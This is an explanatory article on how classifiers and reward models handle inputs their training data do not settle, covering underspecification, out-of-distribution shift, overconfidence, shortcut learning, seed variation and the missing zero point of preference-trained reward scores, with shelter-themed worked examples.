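# How classifiers and reward models categorise inputs their training did not settle

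## What it means for training to leave a case unsettled

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The list may have two labels, as in a spam filter, or many, as in software that sorts a phone's photographs by subject. Engineers usually collect examples that people have labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match those labels. The trained model must label every input it receives, including inputs that resemble none of the examples, and for many of these the examples do not determine the right label.

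*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the standard vocabulary with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The photographs are the inputs and the class names are the labels. The algorithm learns from one part of the collection, the training data. Engineers hold back another part as test data and count how often the classifier labels it correctly. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, so a CIFAR-10 classifier gives even a photograph of a teapot one of the ten class names.

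Reward models have the same difficulty in a different form. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to give responses numerical scores, which developers use to train or select another model, the policy. They build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which scores every possible next word, with a layer that outputs a single number (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 2026). The training data are typically pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the judge's preference, and training adjusts the model to score the preferred response higher. The usual measure of success, as defined in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

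### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and the animals differ only in species and colour (black or white), so there are four kinds of animal. A rule gives each kind one of two labels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The training data contain black cats labelled "cat" and white dogs labelled "dog". These examples fix the labels for two of the four kinds, and four of the 16 rules fit them.

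| Rule | Black cat | White dog | White cat | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by species | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Go by colour | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| "Dog" for white dogs only | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| "Cat" for black cats only | cat | dog | dog | dog |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, but they split two against two on a white cat. A case is unsettled when rules that fit the training data equally well give it different labels. Ten thousand more photographs of black cats would not rule out any of the four. A single labelled white cat would rule out two, though the remaining two would still disagree about a black dog. The white cat is unsettled even though everybody knows it is a cat, because that knowledge comes from outside the training data.

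Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result by the same kind of counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs whose labels are known, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any input outside the data, each label is assigned by the same number of these rules, k^(n−m−1). In the cats and dogs example, k is 2, n is 4 and m is 2, so four rules fit the data and two of them assign each label.

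Real inputs have many more features. At the usual 24 bits of colour per pixel, there are roughly 10^7,400 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so if every possible rule counts, almost every new photograph is an unsettled case. The notion is useful only if we limit the rules to those that a particular training procedure might return. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) did this when it defined underspecification by the number of ways a given procedure can fit the data and still produce different predictions elsewhere.

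For a reward model, scoring functions take the place of rules. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong and shorter. A function that scores correctness and one that scores length then rank every training pair the same way, but they disagree when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) states more generally that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. Length is a realistic example, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, mentions it as a predictor of preference that a reward model may pick up.

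### Three situations under one name

Researchers call most unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution", which is a broad term. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs at all between training and test data. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the term's ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when their result holds only in limited cases. They propose four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For deciding what a model ought to output, it is more useful to divide inputs by whether a right label exists and, if so, whether it is among the labels the model can choose.

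Suppose an animal shelter has a camera at its door and a classifier, trained on daytime photographs, that directs each arrival to the cat wing or the dog wing. One night somebody brings in a tabby. The picture is dark and grainy, but the correct output is still "cat". This is covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the correct label is still one of the known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses the change from day to night as its example. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The white cat is another example. The definition assumes that P(y|x) has a value even for inputs that never occurred in training, and for the white cat that value comes from how people use the word "cat".

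The next arrival is a fox. Neither label is right, so the classifier should abstain, meaning it should decline to give a label and pass the case on. Inputs like this, which belong to none of the known categories, are instances of semantic shift. An ordinary classifier has no way to abstain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a model that has learned only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. Any label it returns will be wrong, but it may still answer with confidence if the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs. Standard training doesn't provide for such inputs. It minimises error on the training data, which, as Du (2025) points out in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, relies on the closed-world assumption that nothing shifts between training and use.

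Then somebody brings in a wolfdog, a cross between a wolf and a dog. The staff know what the animal is, but they have never decided whether wolfdogs go to the dog wing, or whether the shelter takes them at all. A sharper photograph or more knowledge of wolfdogs would not settle this, because the shelter defines the category and has not yet decided whether it includes wolfdogs. The classifier should refer the question to whoever has the authority to answer it, and from then on use the label that person chooses. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the staff go along with it, the shelter ends up with an admission rule that nobody chose.

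The nearest established term for this third situation is concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* defines as a change in the labelling while the inputs stay the same. The shelter has not yet decided how to label the wolfdog, so there is no earlier labelling to change. The term would fit only if the shelter chose a label and later changed it.

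In practice the borders between these situations are not sharp. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as two independent axes, so one input, such as a fox at night, can shift along both. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats each shift as a matter of degree. It also observes that ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, has labels for "beach" and "snow", which would be only background in other collections. Whether a snowy photograph shows a familiar thing in a new setting or a new thing therefore depends on the list of labels.

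The division also affects what a warning system should do. *ImageNet-OOD* distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting failures. If the classifier mistakes the night-time tabby for a dog, a failure detector should raise an alarm, but a new-class detector should not, because cat is a known class. Whether the classifier has failed on the wolfdog is undefined until the shelter decides how wolfdogs should be classified.

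### What a held-out score measures

The test data normally come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out the assumption: training inputs and future inputs are independent draws from a single unknown distribution D. The quantity that the test estimates is the classifier's true risk,

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y] for (x, y) drawn from D,

that is, the probability that classifier h gives the wrong label to a random draw from that source. An input that the source never yields contributes nothing to this probability, whatever label h gives it. A kind of input that makes up one draw in ten thousand contributes at most a hundredth of a percentage point. If the shelter's collection contains only black cats and white dogs, so does the part that the engineers held back, and all four rules in the table score 100%.

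D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs and changed only the random seed, which governs chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images, as the confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, the spread in accuracy was only about double that on the ordinary photographs.

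The same pattern appears in newer speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, again with different seeds. The six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice. The difficulty of the recordings accounts for some of this. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The contrast was smaller for a version of the model with four times the parameters, trained with three seeds, whose error rates spread over 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

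Both teams could measure the spread because the shifted inputs had right answers. An accuracy test cannot include a fox or a wolfdog, because the list has no label to score them against.

Reward models are in the same position. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out preferences and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. It adds that developers collect judgements on one distribution of responses and then optimise a policy that produces another, a complication the shelter does not have.

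### Why some bias is unavoidable

The training data do not settle the white cat's label, but the classifier still assigns one, so its inductive bias must determine which. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit the same data. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction, which excludes some rules from the start, from a preference, which ranks the rules that remain. A learner that is given each animal's species but not its colour has a restriction, because it cannot express the colour rule. A learner that can express all four rules but tends to reach the colour rule first has a preference. In a neural network, the architecture limits which functions are available, and the optimisation procedure selects among those that fit the data equally well.

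A learner needs a bias to generalise beyond its data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who gives every possible rule the same probability and then discards those that contradict the data. They show that the remaining rules divide equally over the possible labels of every new input, so the statistician has learned nothing about any of them. Their example is a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, with three observations in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19 also fits the data and sends 0 to 9.

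The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented colour word, "grue", which the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain. An object is grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose people have observed a thousand emeralds, all of them green. Those emeralds are also all grue, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the first generalisation implies that the next emerald will be blue and the second that it will be green.

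Ebtekar and colleagues argue that inferring a good bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies, so a learner has to start with some bias that did not come from data. Many researchers choose a bias towards simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends this choice by arguing that the impossibility theorems average over data that almost never compress, whereas real data compress very well. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model that fits its data perfectly to success on new data, and that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. The dispute hardly matters for the white cat, because a preference for simple rules excludes the two compound rules but leaves "go by species" and "go by colour", which use one feature each and give opposite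 answers.

### The order of work

The first thing to check is the default, meaning the label a classifier gives an unfamiliar input, or the score a reward model gives an unfamiliar response, if nobody intervenes. This default creates a bias before anybody looks at a hard case. Most current models have also learned from large general collections before they receive any labelled examples, so the next step is to check whether the pretrained model already draws the boundary people intend. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this question in their exchange about smiling faces. If the model does not draw that boundary, the owners of the category can write down what it includes and excludes, and they then need to check whether their text settles cases they had not thought of. Developers can then test the system by searching for inputs on which equally good models disagree and on which it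 might abstain. Some unfamiliar inputs, such as foxes and wolfdogs, will still appear without warning, so the classifier needs monitoring in use. A reward model needs separate monitoring for as long as developers optimise a policy against it, because the optimisation keeps producing responses unlike those the judges compared.

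## Predicting the label a classifier will give an unfamiliar input

A classifier applies the same arithmetic to every input, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. How it labels an unfamiliar input depends partly on that arithmetic alone and partly on the weights that training happened to produce.

### From input to label

A neural network processes an input in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers, the features, which summarise whatever helped to separate the training labels. The last layer then computes a raw score for each label, the logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight for that label, adding up the results and adding a constant, the bias. The classifier returns the label with the highest logit. In a typical Swin Transformer, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the last layer turns 1,536 features into 1,000 logits, one for each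 class (Yousefzadeh, 2023, *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*).

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With K labels and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of label i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

These probabilities sum to one over the listed labels, leaving no probability for "none of these". With K labels, the largest is at least 1/K, and the classifier picks the most probable label even when the probabilities are nearly equal.

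Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" make "cat" 99.3% probable, and so do logits of −20 and −25. A fox that scores very low on both labels, but five points lower on "dog", is therefore labelled "cat" with 99.3% probability. The probabilities estimate how likely each label is, assuming that one of them is right.

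A low top probability can mean that several labels fit the input or that none does. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were markedly less certain about ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes than about other photographs in the collection.

Developers can add a label for everything else, but they have to supply examples of it, and the training data still don't settle which inputs it covers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an "unseen" class that contained cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes.

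### The white cat in numbers

In the earlier example, all the training animals were black cats or white dogs. Suppose the engineers code colour as +3 for black and −3 for white, and shape as +1 for a cat's and −1 for a dog's. With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters, so a linear classifier needs to compute a single number,

z = (colour weight × colour) + (shape weight × shape),

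and the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A positive z means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Below, "logit" refers to this number.

Training starts with both weights at zero and changes them in small steps that make the correct labels more probable. For a black cat, each step adds a small multiple of its code, (3, 1), to the weights. A white dog has the opposite code and the opposite label, so it moves the weights in the same direction. The colour weight therefore stays three times the shape weight. If the engineers stop when a black cat's logit reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for shape.

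| Animal | Colour | Shape | Logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat (in training) | +3 | +1 | 5 | "cat", 99.3% |
| White dog (in training) | −3 | −1 | −5 | "dog", 99.3% |
| White cat | −3 | +1 | −4 | "dog", 98.2% |
| Black dog | +3 | −1 | 4 | "cat", 98.2% |
| White cat, all values × 10 | −30 | +10 | −40 | "dog", practically 100% |

The classifier labels the white cat a dog with 98.2% confidence, close to the 99.3% it gives its training animals, although the training data didn't settle which label the cat should get. The training animals constrain the weights in only one way: three times the colour weight plus the shape weight must equal 5. A colour weight of 0 and a shape weight of 5 also satisfy this. These weights give the training animals the same 99.3%, but they label the white cat "cat", also with 99.3%. The 98.2% is calculated from the white cat's position relative to one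 boundary and doesn't account for other boundaries that fit the training data equally well.

How the engineers coded the two properties determined the outcome. If they had coded both as ±1, the weights would have been equal and the classifier would have given the white cat exactly a 50% probability of being a cat. If they had coded shape as ±3 and colour as ±1, that probability would have been 98.2%.

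The last row has the same conflict between the two cues, but every number is ten times larger. The scaling adds no evidence, yet softmax now gives "cat" a probability of about 4 in 10^18.

### High confidence far from the data

Many neural networks respond to larger inputs in the same way. They are often built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own weighted sum. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the gaps between the logits grow with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the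 top probability then approaches 100%.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Every layer must be linear in pieces. Convolutional, residual and pooling layers all qualify.
- No two labels may have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.
- The result holds for almost every direction, though not for all of them.
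- The input must be free to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs.

To find out how far an input has to move in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network assigned some label 99.9% confidence. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

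Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in its top label was 94.9% on its own test photographs, 76.4% on CIFAR-100, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. An even split across the ten labels would give each 10%. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the pattern that raised confidence most, average confidence rose to 100%.

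A common correction for overconfidence divides all logits by a constant. Confidence then rises more slowly as inputs move away from the training data, but it still approaches 100% because the gaps between logits grow without limit. A radial basis function network can avoid this problem because its logits depend on the input's distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, the logits approach zero, so the probabilities approach an even split across the classes.

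Hein and colleagues also added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them or on the nearby images that made the network most confident. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. The change reduced confidence on inputs unlike any photograph of an animal or vehicle, but not on new kinds of object photographed in a familiar way.

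### Drift towards the training average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs tended to move towards one constant. This constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual loss function, that output gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

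Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple model to tell its inputs from training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the model could not distinguish them, and a score of 1 meant it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant. The Amazon product reviews are weaker evidence than the other datasets, because the researchers kept only those unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network tends to be less confident on its mistakes anyway.

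The researchers traced the drift to the features. During training, the weights of the later layers come to respond to a small number of directions along which training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input fall partly outside these directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. By the last layers, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the label frequencies. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found a related difference by another method. In two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the final features of familiar images had a simpler geometric arrangement than those of unfamiliar ones.

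A classifier can remain confident as its predictions drift toward the constant. If the shelter trained its classifier on 900 cats and 100 dogs, the constant is 90% "cat", so the classifier would tend to label a completely strange input "cat" with fairly high confidence. With equal numbers of each, the constant is 50%, and the label depends on whatever small signal remains from the input.

Kang and colleagues showed how to use the drift towards average predictions. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so a network that drifts towards the averages will favour abstaining. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became more unfamiliar.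 Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because they had no training examples where abstaining was the right answer.

The researchers also report failures. Images altered to deceive a digit classifier produced stronger features than normal images, and the classifier's outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the pictures were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages when the researchers added specks of noise. They suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

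### When the two predictions conflict

For a very strange input, Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts that the classifier will be nearly certain of its label, while Kang and colleagues' observations predict that its output probabilities will be close to the label frequencies. The two results concern different kinds of distance. The theorem applies when an input grows without limit in a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers changes in direction among inputs of limited size.

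The classifier from the worked example can do both. An input coded as +1 for colour and −3 for shape is exactly as large as a training input, but it lies along the one direction that has no effect on the logit. Its logit is therefore 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which gives 50%. Changing the colour to +1.1 gives a logit of 0.15 and a 54% probability of "cat". Multiplying that changed input by 100 raises the logit to 15 and the probability to above 99.9999%. The theorem is limited to "almost every direction" because the original input, (1, −3), would stay at 50% at any size.

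Runaway confidence is most likely when nothing limits the input values. For example, if a classifier expects an animal's weight in kilograms but receives it in grams, that input is a thousand times too large. Drift is more likely when the values have a fixed range and the content resembles nothing the network learned to use, as in a badly blurred photograph.

Neither prediction fits an input that contains strong familiar cues. The white cat is an ordinary size and the classifier relies heavily on its colour, so there is no reason to expect its features to weaken. The same applies to the specks mistaken for wrinkles and to images that an attacker has optimised to contain such cues. Predicting the label for inputs like these starts with predicting which cue will prevail.

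Drift is also an average tendency, so it is a poor guide to how confident a classifier will be about a single unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a fox. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was clearly less confident on average on CIFAR-100 photographs than on its own test photographs. Yet 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 photographs passed a confidence threshold that 95% of its own test photographs passed.

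### Which cue prevails

In the worked example, colour and shape both predicted the training labels perfectly, so accuracy could not have favoured either. Colour prevailed because its code was larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this property availability, and uses synthetic data in which researchers can vary it separately from how well a cue predicts the label. The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, who gave networks pairs of equally predictive image features. The networks mostly came to represent one feature of the pair, typically the one that was easier to read out of the untrained network.

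Simplicity has a similar effect, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. The researchers built datasets in which one feature was simpler than all the others. In one dataset, a single cut-off on the simple feature separated the labels, whereas each complex feature required several. The researchers trained three types of network, then scrambled some of the features in the test data and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other.

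Scrambling the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing, while scrambling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. The networks did not use the complex features, even when more were added. In these datasets, anyone who knew the simplest feature could have predicted the label the networks would give to every input on which the features conflicted.

Simplicity bias is hard to use for predicting how a classifier will label a real photograph, because the photograph's features are not already ranked by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations of the bias used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. For larger networks,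 the best guide is what experiments have found in each domain. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, classifiers trained on ImageNet, unlike people, tend to rely on texture more than shape and on local detail more than the whole image. A reasonable guess is that such a classifier would give a toy cat sewn from leopard-print fabric a label that suits the fabric.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, which they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but is not the rule people intended. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways shortcuts can arise. In the first, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around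 suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' examination that the photograph might lack, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. In the second, the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so the data don't favour either, as with the white cat. A classifier retrained on the same data should still rely on the ink, but it may well label the white cat differently.

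### Different seeds, different rules

The worked example started with both weights at zero, whereas real training starts from random weights. Suppose the colour weight starts at −1 and the shape weight at 3. A black cat's logit is then −3 + 3 = 0, so the classifier still starts at 50% probability on its training animals. Training adds the same 1.5 and 0.5, giving final weights of 0.5 and 3.5. The training animals again get a logit of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. The white cat's logit is now −1.5 + 3.5 = 2, so the classifier gives it an 88.1% probability of being a cat. Every training step moves the weights along (3, 1), so no amount of training on these animals can remove the difference between the two starting points.

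D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different random seeds and measured how often two copies gave the same image different labels. On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, two copies disagreed on 16.0% of images on average. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 50.9%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of classes, since disagreement on ImageNet photographs was 24.5% for the classes that the two collections share, but the ObjectNet figure is still about twice that. The copies all scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, so comparing their accuracy would have revealed little of this disagreement.

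The seed can also change how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. The same researchers trained BERT, a language model, five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to rate the similarity of two sentences. The resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

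The random seed used in training can affect a classifier's calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, on unfamiliar inputs. Two copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, trained with different seeds, had nearly the same calibration on images from four types of camera that had supplied training images. Their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type that had not.

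In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a small network, ResNet-20, on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target. The copies differed only in their starting weights. Two of them scored 95.7% and 96.1% on familiar images, but 26.3% and 80.7% on 114 real radar images taken from a much steeper angle. This test set is small and contains only two of the ten kinds. Rainey and colleagues also picked these two copies from opposite ends of the range of accuracy on another set of real images, so the pair overstates the typical difference. Still, a gap of 54 points on the same images is far too large to be due to chance.

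Availability and simplicity make a model more likely to learn some rules than others, but they may not narrow the choice to one. A prediction about an unsettled case describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and an individual model trained that way can differ from the prediction.

### What holds for large pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and many learned from a single labelled dataset. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and other recent designs. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured how many images from unknown classes also passed. For scores based on the logits, including the top softmax probability, an average of over 60% of the unknown images passed. Confidence on one class of texture photographs, "striped", was indistinguishable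 from confidence on familiar images.

The same happened with text. BART, a pretrained language model, had learned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. More than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI, passed the same kind of threshold. The SNLI figure is less worrying because that dataset uses the same three labels, so a confident answer may well be correct. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, so high confidence there is harder to justify.

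Larger models and broader pretraining help because they produce more features that could separate a new class from the known ones, but the improvement is slow. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale image data. They trained a detector on its features using labelled examples of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no real deployment has. In more than 5% of random pairs of one familiar and one novel image, the detector still rated the familiar image as more novel.

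The two theories of extrapolation carry over less directly. Hein and colleagues' proof does not apply to transformers as it stands, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so are not piecewise linear. Kang and colleagues observed drift in DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, but their largest image classifier was a ResNet-50. Drift in a much larger model is a hypothesis to test on blurred, corrupted or irrelevant inputs before relying on it.

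Pretraining also reduces disagreement between seeds but does not eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues took one large image model pretrained on 300 million images and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. Pairs of copies disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs, less than half the rates for ResNet-50. On the classes shared by both datasets, however, disagreement was 2.7 times as high on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, compared with 2.1 times for ResNet-50. All 30 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so these figures exclude any variation from repeating the pretraining.

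## Predicting how a reward model scores a response unlike its training data

A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features, much as a classifier computes a logit. But its training data usually contain only preferences between pairs of responses, not correct scores, so predicting the score of an unfamiliar response starts with what those preferences can determine about scores.

### From preferences to scores

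Most developers turn preferences into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets it out, every item has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

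This is softmax with two labels. A gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 4 means 98%.

The loss for one training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. Lowering the average loss widens the score gaps that favour the responses judges preferred. If judges disagree about a pair, the gap that gives the lowest average loss depends on how they split. For example, it is 2 points when 88% of them choose the same response.

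### The missing zero point

Suppose the shelter offers an assistant that answers questions from the public, and two reward models score four of its answers.

| Question | Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do you open? | Right time | 1 | 4 |
| When do you open? | Wrong time | −1 | 2 |
| Can my dog eat grapes? | No, they are poisonous to dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Can my dog eat grapes? | Yes | −1 | −1 |

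Both models put a gap of 2 between the right and the wrong answer to each question, so they have the same loss and the same perfect accuracy. The only difference is that Model 2 adds 3 points to every answer about opening times. If the shelter blocks answers that score below 0, it blocks both wrong answers when it uses Model 1, but lets the wrong opening time through when it uses Model 2. If it keeps the two highest-scoring answers as examples for later training, Model 1's scores lead it to keep the two right answers, while Model 2's lead it to keep both answers about opening times, including the wrong one.

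Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. This is because c(x) cancels when the scores of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. When both responses are unacceptable, the judge still picks one, and the data record that choice exactly as they record a choice between two excellent responses. Comparisons of this kind, however many are collected, therefore never fix the score at which a response becomes acceptable.

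Developers who only train a policy can mostly ignore a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The standard method rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

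The pairs don't determine a prompt's offset, but the offset that training produces still carries information about helpfulness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, they kept the 30% of responses that the model scored highest. These responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then removed the offsets by subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, including by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairs.

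A fixed threshold is less dependable. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On a second collection, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that rise may be justified, since HelpSteer2's responses and raters came from different sources. But differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores on HelpSteer2, and for practically none of the variation in human ratings. Many of the score offsets between prompts must therefore reflect something other than helpfulness as people rated it.

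Developers can supply the missing information in several ways:

- **Ratings.** Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In the larger of two sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model without it had slightly higher accuracy on pairs, 76.1% against 75.3%, so a developer who went by the usual measure would have chosen the worse model for this job.
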